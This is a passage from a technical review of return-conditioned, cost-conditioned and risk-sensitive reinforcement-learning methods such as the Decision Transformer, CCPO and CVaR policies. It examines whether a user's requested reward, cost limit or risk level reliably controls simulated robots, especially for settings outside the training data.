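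Nguyen and colleagues then requested an expert's return on nine datasets, averaging over ten training runs each. On the walker's medium-replay data, RvS scored 54.0 and the Decision Transformer 53.4, so RvS had presumably fallen from a higher peak to the transformer's level. The collapse was clearer on the half-cheetah's medium-replay data, where RvS scored −0.4, slightly worse than random actions, and the Decision Transformer scored 34.5.

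This problem had not shown up in published RvS scores because the original RvS work tuned the requested reward separately for each dataset, using test runs in the environment to find the setting where the system worked best. A user who picks a setting for other reasons may pick one where the system works poorly.

### Why the transformer held steady

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer was robust because it could act without relying on the request. It receives the situation and the request as separate inputs, and its attention scores can give the request almost no weight. RvS cannot do this because it feeds both inputs together into one small network.

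To test this, they built a Decision Transformer that merges the situation and the requested reward into one input at every step. This version could not ignore the request. Its performance depended strongly on the requested reward and fell quickly once that reward went beyond the range in the training data. The original model's stability beyond that range may therefore come from ignoring the request.

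The experiment doesn't fully establish the mechanism. The Decision Transformer converts each input into a list of numbers and rescales the list to a standard size, a step called layer normalisation. Doubling an already large request therefore changes the rescaled list very little, which alone would make the dial's effect level off. If the merged input is rescaled in the same way, a very large request would instead leave the robot with little information about its situation. Layer normalisation could therefore also explain saturation in the original model and collapse in the merged one, even if the original model responds to requests inside the range.

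A tester who tries only extreme settings can reach the wrong conclusion, because a robot whose dial does nothing would pass the test. The tester also has to move the dial within the familiar range and check that behaviour changes.

Tanaka and colleagues found some direct evidence that the Decision Transformer also neglects requests inside the range. They tracked the remaining request during the ant's runs, which should approach zero by the end of a run if the subtraction loop is working. Instead, for every request they tried, it fell in a nearly straight line to far below zero, because the ant kept earning reward at about the same pace after reaching its target.

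One possible reason is that the model also receives recent history. When Chen and colleagues cut this history to a single step, the Breakout score dropped from 267.5 to 73.9. They suggest that past steps help the model identify which policy produced the recording. If a few steps already show whether the recorded player was good or bad, the request does little to help the model predict the next action, so training does little to make the model use it.

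### A remedy that aims at saturation

Nguyen and colleagues proposed two changes to training, one for the shortage of good runs and one for the collapse.

1. **Group the runs.** The program sorts the recorded runs by return into 20 bins.
2. **Favour the good bins.** It picks a bin at random for each training example, with probability proportional to

$$\frac{f(b)}{f(b)+\lambda}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\bar r_b-\hat r|}{\kappa}\right)$$

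Here $f(b)$ is the share of runs in bin $b$, $\bar r_b$ is their average return and $\hat r$ is the best recorded return. The constant $\lambda$ is 0.01, and $\kappa$ is the difference between the best return and the 90th percentile of returns.

3. **Inflate the request.** For runs in the top 5%, the program also adds a random positive number to the request at every step, large enough to lift the total to at least the best recorded return.
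4. **Keep the action.** Training penalises the network if its action under the inflated request differs from the action in the recording.

Suppose the best return is 100 and the 90th percentile is 60, so $\kappa$ is 40. A bin with 40% of the runs and an average return of 20 gets a weight of about 0.13, while a bin with 1% of the runs and an average return of 90 gets about 0.39. The training program therefore picks the good bin about three times as often as the poor one, although the poor one holds forty times as many runs. This is gentler than deleting the poor runs, because the program still trains on them.

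The last two steps turn an unfamiliar setting into a familiar one. In the locomotion experiments, the inflated requests ranged from the best recorded return to about 3,460 points above it. For any request in that range, the network learns to do what the best recorded runs did.

| Score when requesting an expert's return | RvS | RvS with remedy | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with remedy |
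|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Average of nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

The averages rose by 18% for RvS and 8% for the Decision Transformer. With favouring good runs as the only change, RvS's performance still dropped quickly when the requested return exceeded the best recorded one. On the half-cheetah's medium data, this change lowered the score from 16.2 to 4.0, whereas inflating requests alone raised it to 40.7. When Nguyen and colleagues inflated the requests of all runs instead of the top 5%, results on the walker's medium-replay data were poor, because the network learnt to answer very high requests with the actions of bad runs.

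Nguyen and colleagues tried capping the requested return with RvS and found that no single cap worked best everywhere. On the walker's medium data, a cap at 80% of the best recorded return worked better than one at 100%. A cap also rules out any improvement on the recordings. Their own method leaves some room for improvement. On two Atari games, Qbert and Seaquest, requesting five times the best recorded return earned far more than that best return, though still only 19.1 and 1.4 on the gamer scale.

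The remedy still aims only for saturation, meaning that a user who asks for twice the best recorded return gets roughly the best recorded return. Nguyen and colleagues say they do not achieve the ideal of matching the request. This hardly matters to someone who only wants high performance, but the delivery robot's owner wants fewer near-collisions than any recorded trip had, and saturation can't provide that.

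### Forcing the model to use the request

Tanaka and colleagues took the opposite approach with their Return-Aligned Decision Transformer, designing it so that the network could not ignore the request. They separate the requests from the situations and actions, then bring them back in through two routes. One is an additional attention step that covers only the current and past requests, so all of its weight must go to them. The other uses the current request to calculate multipliers and offsets, which it applies to the network's internal description of the situation.

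For each dataset, they picked seven evenly spaced requests between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of recorded returns and measured the average gap between the requested and actual returns. They rescaled each dataset so that the lowest request was 0 and the highest was 100. The averages below combine their results for the hopper, walker, half-cheetah and ant.

| Recordings | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned Decision Transformer |
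|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Medium-expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Medium | 28.5 | 20.0 |

A robot with no working dial that always earned exactly 50, the middle of the range, would have an average error of 28.6 over the seven requests. On medium data, the original Decision Transformer did no better. Part of its error may come from random variation between runs rather than from a dial that doesn't work, but the user gets the wrong amount of reward in either case.

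The new design cut the overall locomotion error by about 45%. (The paper's introduction gives 54.9%, which doesn't match its detailed results.) It helped least where the recordings had the least variety. On the half-cheetah's medium data, the error only fell from 36.9 to 36.3. Even when the architecture makes a network use the requested reward, the network still needs examples of the behavior that fits different requests.

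The Atari results were worse. The original model's error was 42.5 on Seaquest, the game on which it had appeared to extrapolate, and 184.1 on Qbert, almost twice the width of the whole range. The new design reduced these errors substantially, to 21.0 and 40.7, but the Qbert error is still larger than a constant 50 would give.

The recordings may also explain why studies of the half-cheetah disagree. Chen and colleagues saw an almost perfect match between request and result, while Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found that several variants of the Decision Transformer showed almost no sensitivity to the request. Tanaka and colleagues measured an error of 7.2 for the original model on medium-replay data, which Chen and colleagues had used, and 36.9 on medium data. How well the dial works can thus depend heavily on which runs the developer recorded, even with the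 same robot and the same kind of network.

It is less clear how much the model gains from seeing past requests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that only the latest request should matter for the next action, and that including earlier ones can lower performance. Tests by Tanaka and colleagues partly support this. On all four robots, removing the rescaling by the current request raised the error more than removing the attention to past requests. On the ant, for instance, the error rose from 15% of the original model's to 42% without the rescaling and to 19% without the attention to past requests. Still, the version with both parts did best.

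All of these requests were inside the recorded range. The merged-input experiment suggests that a model that can't ignore its dial may break down outside that range, and the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer is such a model. There is some evidence against this, because it outscored the original on every locomotion dataset in tests of maximum performance, which researchers normally run with a very high request. But a good score at one high request doesn't show how the model behaves at all requests above the recorded range.

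### Training the direction of the dial

Yang and Zhang identify a different fault in methods that add a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward of each action. Training with a critic often pushes the policy towards high-value actions, whatever total reward the user requested. The system performs well but the dial stops working, so a researcher who looks only at the top score would see this as progress.

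Their own method, Q-Align DT, uses the critic to check direction instead. During training, the program shifts the request up or down by a random amount and compares the critic's estimates for the two resulting actions. The network receives a penalty if the higher request produces the action with the lower estimated value, and none if the order is right, whatever the size of the difference. This matches the definition of direction used here, and Q-Align DT is one of the few methods that explicitly train for it.

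Yang and Zhang report that their method follows requests better than earlier methods on the D4RL tasks. They also prove that, as the request grows without limit, the policy settles on the action that the critic rates highest, which would rule out erratic behaviour at extreme settings. But the proof avoids most of the difficulty by assuming that the recordings cover every possible action, since a critic is least reliable for unrecorded actions. Whether a higher request produces a better result also depends on the critic ranking the two correctly.

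### Removing the best runs from the data

Most of these experiments use data that happen to contain few runs at some returns, but Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created the shortage deliberately in *Double Check My Desired Return*. They deleted the runs with the highest returns from the hopper's medium-replay data, trained several models on the rest and requested returns above and below the new maximum. They repeated this with larger and larger deletions, so the same request could be within the range of one model's training data and above the maximum in another's.

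The Decision Transformer matched the requested reward only where the data had plenty of runs. It missed in the sparse region below the maximum and also above the maximum. QT, a critic-based model built for high performance, also matched requests poorly. Doctor, the method Pei and colleagues propose, stayed closer to the requested reward throughout, and continued to do so for some distance beyond the best remaining run.

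Doctor gets there by checking its own proposals at each step:

1. It draws up to 300 requests from a narrow band around the real one, extending 5% of the best recorded return in each direction.
2. The network proposes an action for each.
3. A critic estimates the total reward that would follow from each action.
4. The program carries out the action whose estimate is closest to the real request.

Accuracy was poor with only two proposals per step and improved as the number rose. The network itself also contributed to accuracy. It learns by filling in randomly hidden parts of recorded runs, and another model trained this way also followed requests better than the Decision Transformer, even without the critic's check. In a separate test on medium data, removing the check raised the average error from 16.2 to 26.2 on the half-cheetah and from 12.0 to 28.6 on the walker.

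A later version of the paper gives a bound for a single decision:

$$|Q^*(a) - g| \;\le\; \rho_N + 2\epsilon$$

Here $g$ is the remaining request, $Q^*(a)$ is the true value of the chosen action, $\rho_N$ is the distance from the request to the nearest true value among the $N$ proposals, and $\epsilon$ is the critic's largest error on any of them. If the request is 100, the closest proposal has a true value of 97, and the critic is never off by more than 5, then the chosen action is worth between 87 and 113. More proposals shrink $\rho_N$ when the network produces actions with values around the request, but they do not reduce $\epsilon$. Nobody can check $\epsilon$ in advance in a region without recorded runs.

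Under this rule, if the request is higher than the estimated value of every proposal, Doctor chooses the proposal with the highest estimate, and raising the request further doesn't change the choice. This is sensible, provided the critic doesn't overrate an action it has little data on.

Doctor did less well with low requests than with high ones. In a maze where the agent earns more reward the closer it is to a goal, requests for 10, 40 and 80 points produced 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. Returns rose with the requests, but the lowest request produced nearly four times the amount requested. A total of 10 may have been impossible, because the agent collects some reward at every step wherever it stands. Pei and colleagues present the three runs as a demonstration of good control, but without knowing the lowest achievable return, one can't tell whether the dial failed in the first run.

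### Detecting unfamiliar territory during a run

In the cases so far, the user's request was unfamiliar. A run that starts normally can also drift into situations unlike any in the recordings, because the model bases each action on a history that includes its own earlier actions. In *Trust Guided Decision Transformer*, Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect this drift during the run.

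Gautam and colleagues' model predicts the next situation as well as the next action, so the program can measure the prediction error once the real situation arrives. They average this error over ten steps and set an alarm at the 95th percentile of the same average on recordings kept out of training. In a maze task, the error stayed above this threshold for long stretches during the ordinary Decision Transformer's runs, and these stretches became more common as a run went on.

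The alarm then determines how much of its history the model uses. At each step, the model computes separate actions from the last 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. It discards every history length whose recent predictions exceeded the threshold, and a critic picks the best of the remaining actions. If none remains, the model uses only the current step.

In the medium-sized maze, this system scored 66.1, compared with 8.2 for the ordinary Decision Transformer. Much of that gain came from adding a critic to the training. The alarm also contributed: without the filter, the same trained model's longest stretch above the threshold was about eight times as long. The gains were smaller in locomotion, where the average rose from 76.2 to 86.3 and the best competing method reached 84.1.

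For a risk dial, the alarm is more interesting than the rule for choosing actions. The rule always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it may well override a request for a modest total reward, as Yang and Zhang found with other critic-based methods. A delivery robot could instead respond to the alarm by slowing down or calling its owner.

The alarm would probably miss the problem with the owner's request for two near-collisions, though. At the start of the trip, the path, speed and history are all ordinary, and only the requested number is new. A model can accurately predict where the robot will be in a second without having any recorded example of how to drive at that setting. Because the request is one of the predictor's inputs, a strange value might disturb its predictions and set off the alarm by accident, but this isn't reliable. A developer could use a simpler method,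 which is to store the requests seen in training and warn the user about any value outside their range or in a gap between them.

Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold has no formal guarantee, because the robot's own actions change the situations it meets. They tested it only in simulations that give the model exact positions and speeds, and camera images might produce a very different pattern of errors.

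### From requested reward to safety

Simulations are well suited to testing how a dial works. Pei and colleagues could delete exactly the runs they wanted missing, which no one can do with the training data of a finished product. Nguyen and colleagues could change one detail of a network and watch its stable behavior collapse. These results concern the training method, and there is no obvious reason they should hold only for hopping robots.

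The results are much weaker evidence of how often a real system would fail. The physics in the locomotion tasks is almost deterministic, so the problem of lucky runs discussed earlier hardly arises. The scores are also averages, typically over 10 to 100 runs of each of three to ten trained models, so a policy that causes a disaster once in 1,000 runs would still score very well in every table above.

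A more basic difficulty is that reward doesn't measure caution. In the walker and hopper tasks, a run ends when the robot falls, so a low total may come from slow, steady walking or from a quick crash, and a request for a low total doesn't distinguish between them. Also, most tests outside the range of the data have used targets above the highest recorded reward, whereas a worried owner wants less risk than in any recorded run.

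One experiment counted harm separately. Pei and colleagues trained Doctor on EpiCare, a simulator in which a policy chooses treatments for patients whose disease it can't observe directly, and each patient may recover or suffer an adverse event. The recordings came from a simulated clinician who avoids risky treatments. They requested 40% and then 80% of the best recorded return, and compared the results with plain imitation of the clinician.

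| Request | Return compared with imitation | Adverse events compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the best return | 22% higher | 52% fewer |
| 80% of the best return | 65% higher | 40% fewer |

Turning the dial down from 80% to 40% therefore reduced adverse events by a further fifth and lowered the return by about a quarter. The Decision Transformer barely responded to the same change. This is the most encouraging result in this group for anyone who wants an adjustable level of risk, but the patients were simulated and only two settings were tested, both within the recorded range.

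It also depended on how patients in the recordings had been treated. In EpiCare an adverse event subtracts as many points as a recovery adds, so a policy could also meet a request for a lower return by harming more patients. It happened to harm fewer, presumably because moderate returns in the recordings came mostly from gentle treatment. With recordings from a careless clinician, the same request might have produced careless treatment, and the achieved return would have matched the request just as closely.

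## Simulated control tasks in which the user sets a cost limit or a level of risk aversion

A cost limit is a more direct measure of caution than a requested reward, because the simulator counts unsafe events separately from reward. Most of the studies below use the same two kinds of task. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for moving fast down a corridor, and each time step outside the corridor or above a speed limit adds one to its cost. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for running in a large circle, and time steps outside a smaller safe zone add to its cost. The robot may be a ball, a car, a drone or a four-legged ant.

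Training on labels treats a limit as a target, so when the limit is 10, a cost of 8 is considered just as wrong as a cost of 12. Even a network whose costs averaged exactly 10 and varied symmetrically around that average would exceed the limit in about half its runs.

### Adding a cost label to the Decision Transformer

Liu and colleagues added a cost label to the Decision Transformer, changed nothing else, and tested it on five tasks with a cost limit of 10. The model exceeded the limit on all five, with an average cost of 4.4 times the limit. On the car's Run task, its cost was almost 12 times the limit, and it earned more reward than the best recorded run.

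Their own model, the Constrained Decision Transformer, changes the training in two more ways. First, it adds the conflicting requests mentioned earlier, which teach the network to give up reward before exceeding the cost limit. Suppose the best recorded run within a cost limit of 10 earned 70 points at a cost of 8. To create an example for a request of 90 points and a cost of 10, the program copies that run and adds 20 to all its reward labels and 2 to all its cost labels. Second, the network outputs a probability distribution over actions and picks one at random from it. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that outputs only one action for each situation is more likely to repeat a mistake at each step, until the robot reaches a situation the recordings don't cover.

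| Version | Reward (0 = worst recorded run, 100 = best) | Cost divided by the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost label only | 86.4 | 4.42 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| The same without conflicting requests | 85.0 | 1.54 |
| The same without random actions | 86.0 | 4.55 |
| Imitation of runs within the limit | 71.0 | 0.39 |

The full model stayed within the cost limit on every task and earned only about three points less reward than the version that ignored the limit. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues held the cost limit fixed and raised the requested reward. When the model was trained without the conflicting requests, the cost kept rising until it exceeded the limit, so a user who changed only the reward dial would also have made the robot less safe.

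Four methods that fix the limit before training did worse than the Constrained Decision Transformer in the same comparison, with average costs between 1.2 and 3.0 times the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how these methods estimate cost. Meeting a limit depends on the absolute cost, which is hard to learn from pre-recorded data. If the estimate is 5 points too low, a policy with a true cost of 15 appears to meet a limit of 10. The same kind of error matters less for reward, because overestimating every policy's reward by 5 points doesn't change which policy is best.

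A limit of 10 was a familiar setting here, because the recordings came from a training agent whose own limit Liu and colleagues raised gradually from 5 or 10 to 80. They then thinned out the most common kinds of run so that the data covered costs and rewards more evenly. The conflicting requests also use only cost limits between the lowest and highest recorded cost. The training therefore doesn't prepare the network for a limit stricter than any recorded run, and Liu and colleagues say that zero violations are still hard to achieve with their model.

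The usefulness of a cost dial also depends on the training data. When the highest-reward runs in the data are also safe, asking for a high reward is nearly enough to keep cost within the limit. Liu and colleagues removed the unsafe runs that had earned more reward than the best safe ones, then trained an ordinary Decision Transformer, with no cost input, on the rest. On two Run tasks, its average cost fell from 3.6 times the limit to just under the limit, and its reward hardly changed.

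### Training at three limits and testing at others

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests its method, CCPO, at cost limits not used in training. CCPO learns by acting in the simulator instead of from old recordings. During training, the robots collect experience only under limits of 20, 40 and 60. The test uses every limit from 10 to 70 in steps of five.

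The method has two parts. The first estimates how much reward and cost will follow from an action under any limit. It does this by splitting each estimate into two lists of numbers:

$$Q(s, a \mid \epsilon) = \psi(s,a)^{\top} z(\epsilon)$$

The list $\psi$ describes the action $a$ in situation $s$ and doesn't depend on the limit $\epsilon$. The list $z$ depends only on $\epsilon$. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the estimate. What the robot learns about the physics of a sharp turn goes into $\psi$ and applies at every limit, so the network only has to predict a new $z$ for a new limit.

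The second part trains the policy. For each of many limits, including ones without any experience, the program works out an improved version of the current policy $\pi$:

$$q(a \mid s, \epsilon) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s, \epsilon)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r - \lambda Q_c}{\eta}\right)$$

$Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the estimated reward and cost, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. For each cost limit, the program solves a small optimisation problem to find the $\lambda$ that keeps the expected cost within that limit. $\eta$ controls how far the policy may move in one update. The policy network then learns to imitate the improved policies at all these limits.

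Suppose a drone can fly fast, for an estimated reward of 10 and cost of 4, or slowly, for a reward of 7 and cost of 1. If the current policy chooses each equally often and $\eta$ is 1, a penalty of 0.5 per unit of cost makes the drone fly fast 82% of the time. A penalty of 2 reduces this to 5%. A stricter cost limit leads to a higher penalty, so it should make the drone fly slowly more often, provided the estimates are right.

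The paper compares CCPO with two simpler ways to make the limit adjustable. One adds the limit to the network's input and trains in the usual way at limits of 20, 40 and 60. The other trains a separate policy at each of those limits and combines the actions of the two policies whose limits are nearest the requested one. For a limit of 30, it averages the actions of the policies for 20 and 40. For a limit of 10, it takes 1.5 times the action of the policy for 20 and subtracts half the action of the policy for 40.

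The table shows the average violation at limits outside the training set. A violation is the number of cost points above the limit, or zero if the robot stayed within it. PPO and TRPO are two standard training algorithms.

| Task | CCPO | Limit added to the input | Blended policies (PPO) | Blended policies (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Circle | 0.83 | 6.29 | 3.40 | 5.59 |
| Car, Circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 11.07 | 9.14 |
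| Drone, Circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 0.21 | 7.23 |
| Drone, Run | 0.33 | 9.96 | 11.18 | 60.39 |
| Ant, Run | 3.25 | 7.76 | 6.73 | 0.03 |

CCPO had by far the lowest violations on three of the five tasks. On the drone's Run task, blended policies had a violation of 60.39, which is larger than most of the limits. Blending assumes that an action halfway between two safe actions is also safe, but it may well not be. If one policy passes a post on the left and the other passes it on the right, averaging their actions steers into it.

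The clearest exception is the ant's Run task, where blended TRPO policies almost never exceeded the limit, while CCPO exceeded it by 3.25 on average. The blended policies earned about 8% less reward, which many owners would accept. On the drone's Circle task, blended PPO policies also violated the limit slightly less than CCPO, but they earned 45% less reward.

Training at more limits doesn't necessarily reduce the blends' violations. With six limits instead of three, the TRPO blend's average violation over all tested limits fell from 48 to 30 on the drone's Run task but rose from 7.8 to 11.9 on the car's Circle task. Both parts of CCPO seem to matter more than the number of trained limits. On the drone's Circle task, removing the split estimates raised the violation at unseen limits from 0.47 to 7.74, and removing the second part raised it to 2.73.

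### Inside and outside the trained interval

CCPO comes with a guarantee. If the trained limits are evenly spaced over an interval, then for any limit $\epsilon$ inside that interval, with a chosen level of confidence,

$$\text{expected cost} - \epsilon \;\le\; \frac{z_{\alpha/2}\,B(p)}{N^{\beta(p)}}\;\sigma K_c\sqrt{M}$$

$N$ is the number of cost limits used in training, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the usual factor for the confidence level, about 2 for 95%. $M$ is the length of the lists in the split estimate, and $K_c$ is the largest value an entry of $\psi$ can take. The proof assumes that each entry of $z(\epsilon)$ is a polynomial of degree $p$ in the cost limit $\epsilon$, plus random errors of typical size $\sigma$. $B$ and $\beta$ depend only on $p$. The bound shrinks as the number of trained limits grows, and it shrinks faster when the model can represent more complicated curves.

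Unlike the coverage bounds for conditioned policies, this result gives some guarantee even for a setting with no training examples, because it assumes that behaviour changes smoothly as the dial moves. However, nobody knows $\sigma$ for a real robot. If behaviour switches abruptly at some limit, say because a drone can no longer complete the circle and has to hover, a polynomial may describe it badly.

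The guarantee applies only within the trained interval, and a small calculation shows why. If $p$ is 2, the program fits a parabola through the values at 20, 40 and 60. The value at 30 is then 0.375 times the value at 20, plus 0.75 times the value at 40, minus 0.125 times the value at 60. At 10, the three multipliers are 1.875, −1.25 and 0.375. If each of the three values has an independent error of the same size, the error at 30 is about 0.85 times that size, and the error at 10 is about 2.3 times. The parabola may also be the wrong curve, which tends to cause larger errors outside the interval too.

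The tests at 10 and 15 are the most interesting for an owner who wants more caution than the system has practised. The ten unseen limits in the range from 10 to 70 also include six between 20 and 60 and two looser ones, 65 and 70. The paper's table pools all ten, and its averages don't quite fit the paper's description. Violations can't be negative, so the average over all thirteen limits must be at least ten thirteenths of the average over the ten unseen ones. On the drone's Circle task, the overall average should therefore be at least 0.36, but the reported figure is 0.32. The ball's Circle task and the drone's Run task have the same problem.

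The averages may cover limits from 20 to 60 in steps of five, which would make nine limits, six of them unseen in training. If so, they provide no evidence about limits stricter than 20. The paper also plots cost at individual limits from 10 to 70 and describes CCPO's response as smooth over that range, but a smooth curve can still lie above the limit. The low averages are therefore good evidence about performance between trained limits, but weak evidence about performance at stricter ones.

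### A newer model for recorded data

In 2026, Bai and colleagues trained a model called RCDT on recorded data. It takes the same inputs as the Constrained Decision Transformer but has a different training objective. They had shown that the guarantee for such a model weakens when few recorded runs combine a high return with a low cost, and the new objective is meant to compensate for this.

- **Weights on runs.** Each recorded run counts in proportion to $e^{\alpha R}\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\gamma(c_{\lim}-C))$, where $R$ is its return and $C$ its cost. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With a reference cost $c_{\lim}$ of 20 and $\gamma$ of 0.1, it gives 0.88 for a run with no cost, 0.5 for a cost of 20 and 0.02 for a cost of 60.
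- **A bonus for value.** Training favours actions that a critic rates highly.
- **A penalty for cost.** A second critic estimates future cost, and training penalises it. The penalty grows whenever the estimated cost is above a reference level and shrinks when it is below.

The last change treats going over the user's limit as worse than staying under it, because lower cost is now better at any label. Bai and colleagues set the reference level to 10 in all experiments and stress that it is not the user's limit, which the user still enters as a label. The penalty may make the robot more careful than necessary at loose limits, but that is less worrying than exceeding the limit.

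The tests covered 34 tasks from a public benchmark, with one trained policy per task and three cost limits for each policy. The limits were 20, 40 and 80 in the Safety Gym simulator, and 10, 20 and 40 in Bullet Safety Gym (which contains the Run and Circle tasks) and in the driving simulator MetaDrive.

| Average over tasks and limits | Reward, older model | Reward, RCDT | Cost ÷ limit, older model | Cost ÷ limit, RCDT |
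|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 0.55 | 0.59 | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| MetaDrive | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The average cost of the older model, the Constrained Decision Transformer, exceeded the limit on 11 of the 34 tasks, while RCDT's did so on 5. With a single policy, RCDT earned more reward than TraC, a method for which Bai and colleagues trained a separate model at every limit, but TraC had somewhat lower costs in all three simulators. In one of the car's circle-tracking tasks in Safety Gym, RCDT's average cost was 2.46 times the limit. In another it was 2.14 times the limit, worse than the older model's 1.78.

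These scores are hard to interpret as a test of a dial because each is an average over the three limits. A robot that ignored its limit and always had a cost of 30 would have ratios of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at limits of 20, 40 and 80, which average 0.875. It would count as safe even though its dial does nothing and it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. In the actual results, plain imitation of the recordings, with no cost input, scored 0.33 on the car's Run task and counted as safe.

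The results at the strictest limit can still be determined for a few tasks. Ratios can't be negative, so if three of them average less than a third, none can be above one. RCDT's averages are that low on five tasks, including the drone's Run task (0.00) and a walking task with a speed limit (0.01), so it must have kept the strictest limit on average on those five. On the other 24 tasks with a passing score, the published numbers don't show whether it did.

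Bai and colleagues also deliberately made the data worse in five tasks where cost comes from moving too fast. In one test they deleted the runs with the highest returns. On the half-cheetah, deleting the top 40% raised the older model's cost from 0.04 to 1.64 times the limit, and RCDT's from 0.08 to 0.75. But the cost of plain imitation fell on the same data, from 13.1 to 4.8, so the remaining runs were probably more careful overall. Perhaps fewer runs combined a return as high as the one requested with a low cost, even though low costs had become more common.

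The other test kept only the best and worst 10% of runs by return. RCDT stayed within the limit on average in all five tasks, although its ratio for the swimming robot rose from 0.46 to 0.94. Both tests select runs by return. Deleting the runs with the lowest costs and then requesting those costs would match the delivery robot's situation more closely.

### The same limit on different tasks

A cost limit that works well on one task can work poorly on another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) normally uses a different limit for each task, from 5 for walking robots to 40 for a robot that must press the right button while avoiding moving obstacles. As a check, Li, Ruan and Geng trained again with a limit of 20 on every task. The table shows results for a standard algorithm that had access to the true costs.

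| Task | Usual limit | Return at the usual limit | Return at a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Push a box to a target | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Press the right button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

For the walking robots, a cost limit of 20 was so loose that it made little difference. On the last two tasks, the same limit reduced the robot's return by 62% and 71%, which Li and colleagues describe as a fall to near zero. The robots kept to the limit, with costs of 19.8 and 18.5, but could do so only by giving up most of the task.

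The units explain much of this. A cost of 20 means 20 steps of walking too fast in one task and 20 steps of contact with obstacles in another, and some tasks make contact much harder to avoid. These limits were fixed in training, so the experiment doesn't test an adjustable dial. It does show that an owner can't assume a setting that was reasonable for a delivery robot on a quiet campus will mean the same in a warehouse, where a familiar number can require unfamiliar behavior.

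The cost limit a user sets is an even less reliable guide to the true cost when the system has learnt the cost from human judgements. Developers often can't write down a formula for unsafe behaviour, so they show people pairs of runs, ask which is safer, and train a network to predict the answers. Li and colleagues replaced the people with simulated judges based on the true costs. When the system learnt from these comparisons in the usual way, the button-pressing robot satisfied its learnt limit but had a true cost of 50.8, above the true limit of 40.

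Li and colleagues trace the error to rare, very bad runs. A robot that has just hit an obstacle is often still among obstacles, so one collision leads to several more and a few runs have very high costs. Comparisons show which of two runs is worse but give little information about how much worse, so the learnt costs were too low for the worst runs. Their method raises the estimated cost of unsafe runs further during training, which brought the true cost down to 37.5.

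### Conditional value at risk

High costs can occur even when the estimates are perfect, because a limit on the average cost allows a few terrible runs as long as the others are good. A user who cares about the terrible runs needs a different dial, usually conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst part of the outcomes. The level $\alpha$ sets how large that part is.

Suppose the delivery robot can go through the main square or around the back, and each route has ten equally likely outcomes, sorted from worst to best.

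| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | −40 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Back route | 40 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

At a level of 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. The square scores 62 and the back route 53, so the robot takes the square. At 0.5, only outcomes 1 to 5 count, and the square scores 35 and the back route 48, so the robot takes the back route. At 0.1, only the first outcome counts, and the scores are −40 and 40. A lower level means more caution here. The robot switches routes somewhere between 0.8 and 0.7, and lowering the level from 0.7 to 0.1 doesn't change its choice.

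To use such a dial, the robot needs to know the spread of outcomes as well as their average. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, use networks that learn this spread. For each action, the network estimates $Z_\tau$, the return at every percentile $\tau$ from the worst outcome (0) to the best (1). The score of an action is then

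$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} Z_\tau \, d\tau$$

The program draws random numbers between 0 and 1, multiplies each by $\alpha$, looks up the returns at those percentiles and averages them. The return estimates don't depend on $\alpha$, so a user can change the level between trips without retraining. The level was never used as a label in training, so no level can be unfamiliar because its label was missing.

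However, the estimates describe what happens if the robot takes an action and then behaves as it did in training. A robot trained to maximise its average return and later switched to a level of 0.1 judges each action by the bad outcomes that could follow if it then went back to maximising average return. It may therefore avoid a narrow bridge that it could cross safely if it stayed careful.

Extreme levels also use very little data. With ten recorded outcomes, a level of 0.1 uses only one. With 1,000 outcomes, a level of 0.01 uses ten, and one unusual run can change their average a lot. If an accident happens once in 200 trips, there is a 61% chance that 100 recorded trips contain none. The robot then has no evidence of the accident, however cautious the setting. A neural network can estimate the missing percentiles, but this is the same kind of guess it makes for a return nobody recorded.

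Another way to build the dial is to give the policy the level of risk aversion as an input, as with a cost limit. Schubert and colleagues describe a 2021 method of this kind by Choi and colleagues, which trains on levels drawn evenly from the whole range. This should leave few gaps in the levels covered, and it lets the robot learn to stay careful for a whole trip. But according to Schubert and colleagues, the method needs far more training experience.

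### Fixed levels in an unfamiliar wind

Schubert and colleagues tested whether a higher level of risk aversion protects an agent when its surroundings change. The agent has to cross a small grid to reach a goal through a gap in a stretch of lava. It can turn left, turn right or move forward, and wind sometimes turns it. There is no time limit, so the only way to fail is to fall into the lava.

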